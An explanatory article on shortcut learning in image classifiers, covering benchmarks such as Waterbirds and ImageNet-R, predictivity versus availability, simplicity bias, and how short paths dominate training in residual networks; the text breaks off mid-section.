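# Shortcut learning in image classifiers: shallow paths, deep paths and generalisation out of distribution

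## What is a shortcut, and what does depth mean inside an image classifier?

Shortcut learning is a common failure in which a machine learning system learns a rule that works on its training data and similar data but breaks down elsewhere. In image classifiers, which assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, the rule often has little to do with the object in the picture. Most photographs of cows also show grass, so a classifier can do well on them by detecting grass, but it will then miss a cow on a beach. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gathers such cases from across the field. In one, a network that detected pneumonia on X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to identify the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and this allowed a fairly good guess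 because pneumonia is more common in some hospitals than in others.

One proposed explanation concerns depth. Detecting grass or a metal token probably takes less processing than recognising a cow or a diseased lung, and a neural network processes an image one layer at a time. If shortcuts are computed in the first few layers, networks that make more use of their later layers might be less prone to them. Stating this idea exactly requires some background on how a classifier works and care with the word "deep", which has more than one meaning in the literature.

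### From pixels to a label

A computer represents a picture as a grid of numbers. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has three numbers per pixel, or about 150,000. Each layer of a neural network computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, then applies a simple nonlinear function, commonly one that sets negative values to zero. The results, called the layer's activations, are passed on. In a convolutional network, each unit in an early layer depends on a small patch of the picture. Units in later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so they depend on larger regions. A vision transformer, the more recent design, cuts the picture into patches and combines information from all of them at every layer.

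The last layer produces one score for each class. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, describe this as the common arrangement, along with the usual measure of error, the cross-entropy loss. For a single image the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 costs about 2.3. Training adjusts the weights, written θ, to make the average over all n training images as small as possible:

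L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)

where xᵢ is an image and yᵢ its label. The formula contains only the images, the labels and the network's probabilities. It has no term for how the network arrives at those probabilities. If one set of weights computes "cow" from the animal and another computes it from the grass, and both give the same probabilities on the training images, then both have the same loss.

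The standard test does not help either. Researchers usually split their data at random into a training set and a test set, so the test images come from the same source as the training images and are called in distribution (ID). An ID test reveals when a network has only memorised its training images, because memorised answers are no use on new ones. But if 95% of the cows in the training set stand on grass, about 95% of those in the test set do too, so a network that relies on the grass rule still passes. To expose the rule, researchers need out-of-distribution (OOD) images, which differ systematically from the training images.

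### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues illustrate the problem with a toy task in which a small three-layer network has to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training set, the stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The moons are also smaller than the stars. The network could classify every training image correctly by at least three rules, based on the object's shape, the number of white pixels, or the object's location. A fourth rule, labelling any image with white pixels a star, fails on the training set because both kinds of picture contain white pixels.

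All three successful rules also pass the ID test. Different OOD images are needed to separate them:

| Rule | ID test images | Objects in new corners, same sizes | Objects of random size, same corners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | works | works | works |
| Number of white pixels | works | works | fails |
| Location | works | fails | works |

The network in the example had learned the location rule. It did very well on new images with the usual layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers controlled for location. In *Shortcuts*, an essay for a general audience in The Gradient, three of the same researchers point out that location and shape are equally valid solutions given the training set, so there is no reason to expect the network to prefer shape. People still expect it to because they classify by shape themselves.

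A shortcut feature is a property of the image that predicts the label in the training data but not under the shift of interest. (Some papers call it a "spurious feature".) A core feature still predicts the label under that shift. Both definitions are relative to a shift, as the table shows. The number of white pixels is a shortcut feature if the objects change size, but it still predicts the label if they only change places. The network's design also affects which shortcuts it can learn. Geirhos and colleagues note that a convolutional network could not have used location as a shortcut, since convolution treats every part of the image alike.

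### Waterbirds and the ImageNet test sets

It is harder to know which property a network uses when the images are photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, addressed this by building Waterbirds, a dataset in which they controlled the shortcut. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The label is the kind of bird, waterbird or landbird. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. Bird and background together make four groups, and the smallest, waterbirds on land, has only 56 of the 4,795 training images. In the test set, half the birds of each kind appear on each background.

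Worst-group accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on whichever of the four groups it handles worst. A classifier that uses only the background has an average accuracy of 95%, weighted by the proportions of the training set, but a worst-group accuracy of zero. Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, in the ordinary way, and it scored 97.3% on average and 60.0% on its worst group. The network therefore made some use of the birds, but it relied on the background enough to misclassify two in five images in its worst group. Training accuracy did not reveal the problem, since it was 100% even for the rarest group.

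The same researchers use CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, to test whether a classifier of hair colour (blond or dark) relies on gender. Blond men are the smallest group. Other common tests start from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation images at five levels of severity. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 paintings, toys, embroideries and other renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2019) introduced ImageNet-Sketch,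 which matches ImageNet's validation set in classes and size but contains only sketch-like images.

These test sets can be very hard for a network trained only on photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 mislabels 7.9% of ordinary photographs from the 200 classes and 63.9% of the renditions. Unlike a drop in accuracy on Waterbirds, a drop on ImageNet-R does not identify the shortcut, because a cartoon lighthouse differs from a photographed one in texture, colour, outline and background all at once. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that no method improved robustness consistently across every kind of shift they tested, so a claim that a network "generalises better OOD" needs to name the test.

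### Three meanings of "deep"

The most familiar meaning of depth is nominal depth, the number of layers in the architecture, such as the 50 in ResNet-50. Training does not change nominal depth, and it can be misleading. Each block in a ResNet has a skip connection that adds the block's input to its output. If the input is h and the block computes r(h), the next block receives h + r(h). A block whose r(h) is close to zero counts towards nominal depth but does almost nothing. Skip connections also let a signal cross the network by many paths, some of which pass through only a few blocks.

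A second meaning of depth is the first layer from which a feature is easy to decode. Researchers usually measure this with a linear probe, which Alain and Bengio introduced under that name. Researchers freeze the trained network, record the activations h of one layer for many images, and train a separate linear classifier, softmax(Wh + b), to predict the label from h. Only the probe's own weights, W and b, are trained. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a probe on the raw input misclassifies 99% of validation images. The error falls to 94% after the first of the sixteen blocks, 77% after the eighth, 51% after the thirteenth, and 31% after the last.

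A layer cannot add information about the image that its input lacked, so everything about the lion in the picture is already in the pixels. The label becomes easier to read in later layers because the network gradually puts this information into a form that a weighted sum can use. A probe measures how accessible the information is at a given layer. Probes can also target something other than the label, such as the background in Waterbirds, so they can be used to find the layer at which a shortcut feature becomes readable and the layer at which a core feature does. Readability usually rises by degrees, so the answer depends on what accuracy one chooses to count as "readable".

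The layer at which the class can be read off varies even among networks with the same number of layers. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) measures how well each layer supports classification in 72 combinations of dataset and architecture. On EuroSAT, a satellite image dataset, accuracy stops rising by mid-depth for nearly every family of network. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs of everyday things, it mostly climbs to a plateau in the late layers. Features can also progress from simple to complex across layers without a design that imposes this order. A vision transformer can combine distant patches from the first layer on, but Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, found that one trained for classification develops a spatial hierarchy from early to late layers, much like the one in the primate visual cortex.

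A probe cannot show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. The third meaning of depth, deep-layer reliance, is the degree to which a trained network's predictions depend on connections in its later layers. To measure it, researchers have to work out which connections a prediction depends on, for instance by disabling some of them and observing how the output changes. *Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does this by extracting a circuit, the weighted graph of internal connections that carries a network's prediction on a given set of images.

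A hypothetical network shows how the three can differ. Suppose it has ten blocks with skip connections and performs a task like Waterbirds. Block 2 computes a number b, which is +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. Block 8 computes a number s, which is +1 for the shape of a waterbird and −1 for the shape of a landbird. The skip connections carry both numbers unchanged to the last layer, which combines them into a score and outputs "waterbird" if the score is positive.

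If the last layer computes 3b + s, a waterbird on land scores −3 + 1 = −2, which is wrong. Switching off block 8 sets s to 0 and changes the score to −3, so the answer stays the same. This holds for every image, because 3b always outweighs s. If the last layer computes b + 3s instead, the waterbird on land scores −1 + 3 = 2, which is correct, and switching off block 8 lowers the score to −1 and reverses the answer. Both versions have ten blocks, and in both a probe finds the background from block 2 onwards and the shape from block 8 onwards, but only the second version's answers depend on block 8. Forty more blocks that add nothing to their input would raise the nominal depth to fifty without changing any of these results.

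The example also shows why reliance is hard to measure. For a waterbird on water, the second version scores 4 with block 8 and 1 without it, but the answer is "waterbird" both times. A researcher who tested only common pairings of bird and background, and counted only changed answers, would conclude that neither version relies on block 8. The versions do differ in how much the score changes, because switching off the block lowers it by 1 point in the first and 3 points in the second. Any figure for deep-layer reliance therefore depends on which images are tested and what counts as a change.

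### The depth explanation as four claims

Wang and colleagues gave an early version of the idea in the paper that introduced ImageNet-Sketch. In their example, the shape of the shell and feet distinguishes a tortoise from a sea turtle, but a small patch of background is also a good clue because sea turtles mostly appear in the sea and tortoises on land. The early layers of a convolutional network work on small patches and can detect their colour and texture. Wang and colleagues reasoned that if these layers already supply features that predict the label, the higher layers can use them directly and may never have to learn anything about the object as a whole. To prevent this, they attached a small classifier to each location of an early layer and trained that layer to make the small classifier fail, while the full network still had to get the label right.

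Later work adds the role of training and the measurement of reliance. Put together, the explanation consists of four claims:

1. Shortcut features need few layers. A network can compute a background, a texture or a watermark in fewer layers than it needs for the shape of an object.
2. Training favours short paths. Among the many routes from input to output, those that pass through few blocks learn first, and a shortcut feature that they can compute gets a head start.
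3. Networks that rely more on their later layers base their predictions more on core features.
4. Such networks are more accurate OOD.

None of the four includes nominal depth. The explanation predicts only that what a network does with its later layers matters, not that a network of 152 layers will beat one of 50.

The claims also need different evidence. Probes can test the first, and testing the second requires observing networks during training. The third depends on the first, because if the invented network computed the background in block 8 and the shape in block 2, relying heavily on block 8 would mean relying heavily on the shortcut. The fourth is the easiest to check, because it requires only a measure of reliance and an OOD test set, not knowledge of which features any network uses. It could therefore be true while the third is false, if the networks that rely on their later layers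 also differ from the others in some way that helps them OOD, such as their pretraining data.

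## Why do classifiers prefer a feature that predicts less well?

The ResNet-50 of Sagawa and colleagues relied heavily on the background in Waterbirds even though the bird predicts the label better, so it did not select features purely by how well they predict the label. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues explain such cases with two quantities in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023). Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input. A network may prefer a feature that predicts less well if it is much more available than the alternative. "Prefer" here means only that the network's answers depend more on that feature than on the other.

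### Setting predictivity and availability separately

Ordinary photographs offer no way to adjust the two quantities independently, so Hermann and colleagues generated artificial inputs of 100 numbers each. Every input starts from a shortcut feature z_s, a core feature z_c and a label y, which is either +1 or −1. Each feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1 centred on yμ, so it tends to be positive in one class and negative in the other. Its predictivity ρ is the probability that its sign matches the label, and depends only on μ:

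ρ = ½(1 + erf(μ/√2))

Here erf is the error function, which gives areas under the bell curve. A feature is 90% predictive when μ is 1.28 and 85% predictive when μ is 1.04.

Availability has two controls. Amplification multiplies a feature by a number α before spreading it over the 100 inputs in a random direction w:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

Amplifying a feature, for example by multiplying it by 64, does not change its sign, so its predictivity stays the same. Amplification represents features that vary strongly or recur in many parts of an image. The other control, nesting, passes a feature through a random network of several layers before adding it to the input, so a classifier has to undo those layers to recover the feature. Most of the experiments use amplification alone.

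To find out which feature a trained network uses, the researchers tested it on a 30-by-30 grid of values of z_s and z_c. Many points on the grid combine a shortcut feature that indicates one class with a core feature that indicates the other. Let A_s be the share of points where the network's answer matches the sign of z_s, minus the share where it does not, and let A_c be the same quantity for z_c. Then:

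reliance = |A_s| − |A_c|

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

A network that uses only the shortcut feature has a reliance of 1, and one that uses only the core feature has a reliance of −1. The optimal classifier makes the fewest errors on data of this kind. It serves as the baseline because even it gives some weight to the shortcut feature if that feature adds information.

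### A two-feature example

Take a core feature with a predictivity of 0.90 and a shortcut feature with 0.85, and let them have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, as in the experiments. The optimal classifier computes roughly 0.42z_s + 1.03z_c, answers +1 if the result is positive, and is right 90.7% of the time. Now suppose that training produces a network that computes 1.5z_s + z_c instead. (These weights are hypothetical.)

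For an input with z_s = 1 and z_c = −1, the optimal score is −0.61 and the network's score is +0.5. The network's prediction matches the less predictive feature and is wrong for 77% of such inputs. Its reliance is about 0.18, compared with −0.67 for the optimal classifier, so its shortcut bias is about 0.85. A network can have a positive bias and still rely more on the core feature, as one with a bias of 0.5 would with these settings.

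An in-distribution test would hardly reveal the problem, because the network is right 89.7% of the time, one percentage point below the optimum. But if a shift makes the average of z_s the same in both classes, the network's accuracy falls to 72%, while the classifier that was optimal before the shift still reaches 84%.

Amplification can push training towards such a solution. Suppose the network receives 64z_s and z_c. If a linear model starts with zero weights and takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error, each weight changes in proportion to the average of input times label. This average is 64 × 1.04, or about 66.6, for the shortcut feature and 1.28 for the core feature. The shortcut weight also multiplies an input that is 64 times z_s, so the score depends on z_s about 3,300 times as strongly as on z_c. A linear model can recover from this start because its squared error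 is lowest at the optimal weights whatever the amplification, but a nonlinear network is not guaranteed to recover.

### Nonlinearity creates the bias and depth amplifies it

The experiments of Hermann and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. They trained fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from all units of the previous layer, on 3,200 examples at a time. Linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between their layers, stayed close to the optimal classifier. A single hidden layer (between input and output) of nonlinear units was enough to create a shortcut bias. This held for ReLU units, which set negative values to zero, and for Tanh units, which squeeze values into the range from −1 to 1. When both features were 90% predictive, nonlinear networks preferred the amplified one. With enough amplification, they could prefer it even when it was less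 predictive.

The researchers then held the data constant, with an amplification ratio of 64 and a shortcut feature that was 85% predictive, and varied the width and depth of ReLU networks. Shortcut bias increased with the number of layers.

This rules out a naive version of the depth explanation, in which extra layers protect a network from shortcuts. It does not rule out the four claims set out earlier, since none of them concerns nominal depth. The experiment was also an unusual test of depth, because a single weighted sum can extract either feature from the input. The extra layers were unnecessary, so the result may not carry over to photographs in which recognising the object takes many layers. But it does show that a network can prefer a shortcut feature even when the shortcut does not need fewer layers than the core feature.

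### The neural tangent kernel account

The theory behind these results concerns very wide networks with one hidden layer. Training such a network approximates kernel regression, which predicts the label of a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. Here the similarity is given by the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output on another. The kernel's form depends on the activation function.

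A kernel can be split into basic patterns, its eigenfunctions. Each has an eigenvalue, which determines how fast the network learns that pattern. On a simplified version of the synthetic data, a linear network has only one pattern with an eigenvalue above zero, and its output is a multiple of that pattern. If a feature becomes slightly more available, the output grows or shrinks but keeps its shape, so neither feature gains on the other. A ReLU network has two such patterns, and a change in availability alters the proportions in which the output mixes them. Hermann and colleagues calculated how sensitive the output is to each feature's availability. The difference between the two sensitivities has the same sign as:

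α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c²

A ReLU network should therefore favour the feature with the larger product of α and μ. If two features are equally predictive, they have the same μ, so the network should favour the one with the larger amplification. With the example's μ values of 1.04 and 1.28, it should favour the shortcut feature once that feature's amplification exceeds the core feature's by about 24%.

The formula predicts the direction of the bias more reliably than its size. The difference first appears in a ninth derivative, so very small changes in availability have almost no effect. The derivation also replaces the ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation and assumes that each class forms a tight cluster.

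Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, object to the last assumption, because real images of one class vary a good deal. They studied linear networks on data in which most examples belong to clusters where the shortcut feature agrees with the label. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other, a cluster that holds a share π of the data, with its centre at distance m from the origin, has the following influence on the trained network's output:

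πm / (v + πm²)

where v is the average variance within clusters. For m = 1 and v = 0.5, a cluster with 45% of the data has an influence of 0.47 and one with 5% has 0.09. If v is only 0.001, the figures are 0.998 and 0.98. With realistic variance, then, even a linear network can favour the shortcut feature. This is compatible with the nearly unbiased linear networks of Hermann and colleagues, whose data had a linear rule as the best possible classifier. On clusters of unequal size, the linear rule with the smallest squared error may not be the one that makes the fewest mistakes.

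### Availability in images

Hermann and colleagues next drew images that each contained a circle and a square. The circle's colour was the shortcut feature and the square's colour was the core feature. A ResNet-18 was more biased towards the circle when the circle was larger. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased towards it even when its colour was less predictive than the square's. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than the object does, which may be one reason networks use them.

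The tests on Waterbirds kept the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varied the background's. As the background became more predictive, a ResNet-18 improved on images where bird and background indicated the same label and got much worse on images where they conflicted. An optimal classifier's performance would have changed far less. Portraits from CelebA gave a similar result when the label was "attractive" and the competing feature was a smile.

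Such a gap shows that the background has some advantage besides its predictivity. To find out what the advantage is, the researchers edited the images. Accuracy on conflicting images rose when they enlarged the bird, and also when they deleted parts of the background, turned it grey, blurred it or added noise to it. Enlarging the bird also makes the bird more available, but the other edits change only the background. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet showed the same sensitivity, although pretraining helped.

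Lim and colleagues measured availability by computing the tangent kernel of a pretrained ResNet-18 on 500 training images and checking how closely a given set of labels aligned with the kernel's eigenvectors with large eigenvalues. On both Waterbirds and CelebA, labels based on the shortcut feature aligned better than the true labels did. The researchers had chosen these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's mistakes on the test set, so the comparison confirms that a shortcut already in use is highly available, but it does not show that the measure would find an unknown shortcut.

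### Simplicity bias

Two papers from 2020 had already found networks that preferred the less predictive feature. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on images of shapes that varied in colour and texture. Before training, a linear probe on the upper layers could decode colour best, then shape, then texture. When two of these features predicted the label equally well, training strengthened the one that had been easier to decode at the start, favouring colour over shape and shape over texture.

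They also trained a five-layer network on lists of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each list contained a linear feature, which a weighted sum can extract. The other half contained a feature that requires an exclusive-or (XOR), which is true if exactly one of two inputs is 1. No weighted sum can compute XOR. The network relied more on the linear feature, even though it matched the label only 80% of the time and the XOR feature matched it 90% of the time.

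In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) connected this behaviour to simplicity bias, the tendency of standard training to find simple functions. Other researchers had used simplicity bias to explain why networks generalise well. Shah and colleagues defined a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as well as the feature allows. A linear feature needs one piece. A "5-slab" feature, whose values alternate between the classes in five bands, needs four, and a 7-slab feature needs six.

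In one test, a classifier could reach at most 95% accuracy using only the linear feature, but 100% using any one of many 7-slab features. Fully connected networks with one or two hidden layers scored between 94.0% and 94.9%. When the researchers scrambled the linear feature, accuracy dropped to 50%, so the networks had learned nothing useful from the slabs. The same networks reached 100% when trained on data without the linear feature, which means they could learn the slabs.

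Shah and colleagues found the same pattern in images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck. The digit and the photograph each indicated the class, but ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 used only the digit, so a large nominal depth did not help either. Another standard network, GoogLeNet, classified the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy, so they were not too hard to classify.

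### Are "simple", "available" and "computable in few layers" the same?

These descriptions often pick out the same feature, but the experiments above include pairs for which they differ:

| Source | Pair of features | Pieces in the boundary | Hidden layers needed | Preferred feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann and Lampinen | linear, XOR | 1, more than 1 | 0, 1 | linear |
| Shah and colleagues | 5-slab, 7-slab | 4, 6 | 1, 1 | 5-slab |
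| Hermann and colleagues | amplified, unamplified | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | amplified |

In the first row, the preferred feature is simpler and needs fewer layers. In the second, it is simpler, but one hidden layer is enough for either feature. In the third, the two features are equally simple and need the same small number of layers, so only amplification separates them. The nesting experiments match the depth explanation most closely. Hermann and colleagues gave both features the same amplification but nested the core feature under more layers, and networks preferred the feature nested under fewer.

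One result from Hermann and Lampinen goes against the depth explanation. A patch of 10 by 10 pixels was enough to tell the textures in their images apart, whereas the shapes filled a square of up to 128 by 128. Texture should therefore need fewer layers of a convolutional network, but shape was easier to decode from the untrained network, and the trained network preferred it when both features predicted the label.

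Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, varies availability while keeping the number of layers fixed. Each feature is the parity of a hidden half of a bit string, meaning whether that half contains an odd or even number of ones. A string of 4 bits has 6 possible halves, and a string of 20 bits has 184,756. One hidden layer can compute the parity in both cases, but the longer string's parity is much harder to learn because the network has to find the right half. Paren also lists other definitions of simplicity, including the number of parameters needed and the length of the shortest description. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, give a rigorous definition for networks with one hidden layer. Paren expects these measures to agree closely except on specially constructed functions, so the distinctions may matter less for photographs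 than for synthetic data.

"Available" is the broadest of the three terms, but using it can make the explanation circular. If availability means whatever makes a network use a feature more than its predictivity warrants, then networks overuse available features by definition. The claim is informative only if researchers measure availability separately, for instance by amplification, by a probe on the untrained network or by the tangent kernel.

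### Can the preference change?

Availability also depends on the network. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* repeats the test with joined digits and photographs.

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025), networks with ReLU units again relied on the digits alone, and their accuracy on the photographs was no better than chance. Activation functions that the researchers trained for the purpose shifted the preference towards either the digits or the photographs. Gradient descent therefore does not make the preference inevitable, although the networks still came to rely mainly on simple features after enough training. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) also reports a method, based on the spectrum of the network's weights, that gets networks to use the photographs.

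Theorists disagree about what happens late in training. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, trained networks on coloured digits and found that colour dominated early in training, before the digit's identity came to dominate. Smaller batches of training images, which make each training step noisier, reduced the shortcut bias. Their theory reproduces the effect of noise but assumes that separate parts of the network handle the two features. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses a case in which the features interact, and finds that the simpler shortcut feature eventually suppresses the core feature.

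Which feature a classifier prefers also depends on the amount of training data. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat learning as an attempt to describe the training labels in as few bits as possible. A rule takes L bits to state, plus D bits per example to correct its imperfect predictions, so describing N labels takes L + N·D bits. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits plus 0.3 per example, and a shape rule takes 1,100 bits plus 0.1 per example. The colour rule gives the shorter description up to 5,000 examples, and the shape rule does beyond that. Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on coloured digits switched between features in the order this theory predicts.

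More data can also favour a shortcut feature, however. Some of their images also contained watermarks drawn from a large set of random patterns. These predicted the label very well in the training data, but a network had to memorise many patterns to use them. According to the theory, a network will ignore the watermarks while data is scarce and switch to them once it has enough examples. The watermarks are more complex than the core feature, so a preference for simple features protects the network from this shortcut.

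## Why do short paths through a network tend to learn first?

In their nesting experiments, Hermann and colleagues found that networks rely more on the feature they can extract in fewer layers. The second claim of the depth explanation, that short paths learn first, would explain this by giving a head start to features those paths can compute. Support for the claim comes partly from measurements on residual networks and partly from the mathematics of much simpler linear networks.

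### Eight paths through three blocks

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, introduced the path view of a ResNet. Take a network of three blocks with input y₀. Block i computes fᵢ of whatever it receives and adds the result to it, so the output is:

y₃ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)) + f₃(y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)))

The structure is easier to see if each fᵢ merely multiplies its input by a number aᵢ. The output is then (1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)(1 + a₃) times y₀, which multiplies out to:

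1 + a₁ + a₂ + a₃ + a₁a₂ + a₁a₃ + a₂a₃ + a₁a₂a₃

Each of the eight terms is one path. The 1 is the path that skips every block, and a₁a₃ is the path that goes through only blocks 1 and 3. If a₁, a₂ and a₃ are all 0.1, the paths of length 0, 1, 2 and 3 contribute totals of 1, 0.3, 0.03 and 0.001, respectively.

Each additional block doubles the number of paths, so n blocks give 2ⁿ paths. The number that go through exactly k blocks is the binomial coefficient C(n, k), the number of ways to choose k blocks out of n. Veit and colleagues ran most of their experiments on a 110-layer ResNet with 54 blocks, which has about 18 quadrillion paths. Only one path goes through all 54 blocks, and more than 95% go through between 19 and 35.

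A short path can run through late layers. For example, one of the 54 paths of length 1 skips the first 53 blocks and uses only the last. Even if short paths learn first, that does not mean early layers learn first or that shortcut features sit in early layers.

### Removing blocks and measuring gradients

Veit and colleagues tested how much the paths depend on each other by deleting blocks from trained ResNets, leaving only the skip connections in their place. For comparison, they deleted single layers from a 15-layer VGG, a convolutional network without skip connections, and each deletion reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 to chance. Deleting one ResNet block made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that reduce the image's resolution, where the effect was modest. The error rose gradually as they deleted more blocks, and was still around 20% after ten deletions. Shuffling the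 order of the blocks also raised the error gradually.

Counting paths suggests that the ResNet tolerates the removal of a block so well because short paths are unlikely to include that block. Removing one of 54 blocks breaks half of all paths, but only 9% of those that go through five blocks and 31% of those that go through 17. The VGG has a single path, so any deletion breaks it.

Veit and colleagues next measured the gradient, the set of derivatives that determines how far each weight moves in a training step, along paths of different lengths. They ran images through the whole trained network, chose k blocks at random, and sent the gradient back through those blocks, using only the skip connections of the others. They repeated this 1,000 times for each k and found that the size of the gradient reaching the input fell roughly exponentially with k. To estimate the total contribution of each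 path length, they multiplied the average gradient size by the number of paths of that length. Almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

The very shortest paths are too few to contribute much, and too little gradient gets through a typical path of 27 blocks. If every block shrinks the gradient to a quarter, for example, the paths of length k contribute C(54, k)/4ᵏ in total. This contribution is largest at 10 and 11 blocks, and lengths 5 to 17 account for about 97% of the sum over all lengths.

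Veit and colleagues also tested whether a network could be trained without the long paths. They trained a new network with a random 23 of its 54 blocks active for each batch of images, so the paths averaged 11.5 blocks and never exceeded 23. Its test error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the ordinary network, and the difference was not statistically significant.

The gradient measurement has some limits as evidence that short paths learn first. It was taken after the network had finished training, so it does not show the order in which paths learned. It also adds up the sizes of gradients without regard to their directions, although gradients that point in opposite directions cancel.

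The dominant paths are short only in relation to the whole network. Each block contains two convolutional layers, so these paths are 10 to 34 layers deep. With the usual filters of 3 by 3 pixels, a path through eight such blocks covers a square of 33 by 33 pixels, slightly larger than a whole CIFAR-10 image (32 by 32). Many of the favoured paths are therefore long enough to cover a whole object. The experiment shows that training favours paths shorter than average, but not that it favours paths too short to recognise an object.

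### Nonlinear blocks mix the paths

The eight-term formula is exact only for linear blocks, because a nonlinear block's output for a sum of signals is not the sum of its outputs for each signal. Suppose that block 2 squares its input, and that y₀ and f₁(y₀) both equal 1. Block 2 receives their sum, 2, and produces 4. The signal that skipped block 1 would have produced 1 on its own, and so would the signal that went through block 1. The remaining 2 comes from combining the signals and can't be assigned to either path alone.

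Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derive a formula that includes such interactions. They multiply the output of each block by a scale λ and expand the whole network in powers of λ:

z + λ Σ Fᵢ(z) + λ² Σ Fⱼ′(z)Fᵢ(z) + …

Here z is the input to the first block, Fᵢ is what block i computes, and Fⱼ′ is the derivative of Fⱼ. The second sum runs over all pairs in which block i comes before block j. In the squaring example, the λ² term equals 2, the part that belonged to neither path. The output of the path through both blocks, F₂(F₁(z)), appears only in the λ³ term.

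Dherin and Munn present the expansion as a proof that a ResNet is an ensemble of shallower models. The expansion has at least C(n, k) terms of order k, which confirms the count of paths. But a term such as Fⱼ′(z)Fᵢ(z) contains a linear approximation of block j rather than the block itself, and they acknowledge that the higher-order terms are hard to interpret.

The expansion also shows that the influence of long combinations depends on λ, which the designer chooses. At λ = 1, the number of terms grows so fast with depth that the output can explode, which explains why deep ResNets have relied on normalisation layers to rescale their activations. At λ = 1/n, the contribution of each of the 1,431 pairs of blocks in a 54-block network is multiplied by 1/2,916. Dherin and Munn trained networks of thousands of layers without normalisation at this setting, although values nearer 1/√n gave better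 accuracy.

The path view works better for gradients than for outputs. By the chain rule, the derivative of the three-block network is (1 + f₃′)(1 + f₂′)(1 + f₁′), which expands into eight terms whether or not the blocks are linear, although each derivative depends on what the earlier blocks did to the image. The objection therefore doesn't apply to the way Veit and colleagues separated the gradient by path. The share of a nonlinear network's prediction that comes from short paths cannot be defined as exactly.

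Veit and colleagues attributed the value of short paths to trainability, since a gradient that has to cross every layer may vanish. In *ResNets Are Deeper Than You Think*, Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand (2025) looked for a further benefit. They took RepVGG-A2, a trained 23-layer network without skip connections around its nonlinear units, and trained it further with a penalty that pushed its ReLU units towards passing their input on unchanged. This shortens paths, because only nonlinear units count towards a path's length. In one version, the penalty could make individual channels of a layer linear, which left a mixture of short and long paths. In the other, it could only make whole layers linear, so all paths stayed equally long.

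At the same average path length, the mixture was more accurate on ImageNet once that average fell below about 12 nonlinear units, and its lead grew as the networks became shallower. Most of the gap disappeared when Ali Mehmeti-Göpel and Wand repeated the comparison on CIFAR-100, starting from a ResNet. Both versions began as the same trained network, so differences in trainability probably didn't cause the gap, although the researchers caution that networks trained from scratch might behave differently. The tests covered only in-distribution data, but for such data they suggest that short paths help a network fit natural images, so using them is not in itself a defect.

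It is unclear whether the average length of an architecture's paths predicts accuracy better than nominal depth does. In *The Effective Depth Paradox*, Fischer and Pitts (2026) calculated this average for eight convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and found a correlation with accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.94 for nominal depth. They concede that eight networks from three families are too few to distinguish between the two measures.

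### A race between two linear paths

The effect of length is easier to isolate when paths share no weights, as in a linear network with two parallel paths from one input to one output. A path of length L multiplies its input by L weights. If these weights all equal w, the path has strength a = w^L. The network multiplies its input by the total strength of the two paths. Training minimises the loss ½(s − total)², where s is the target for this total.

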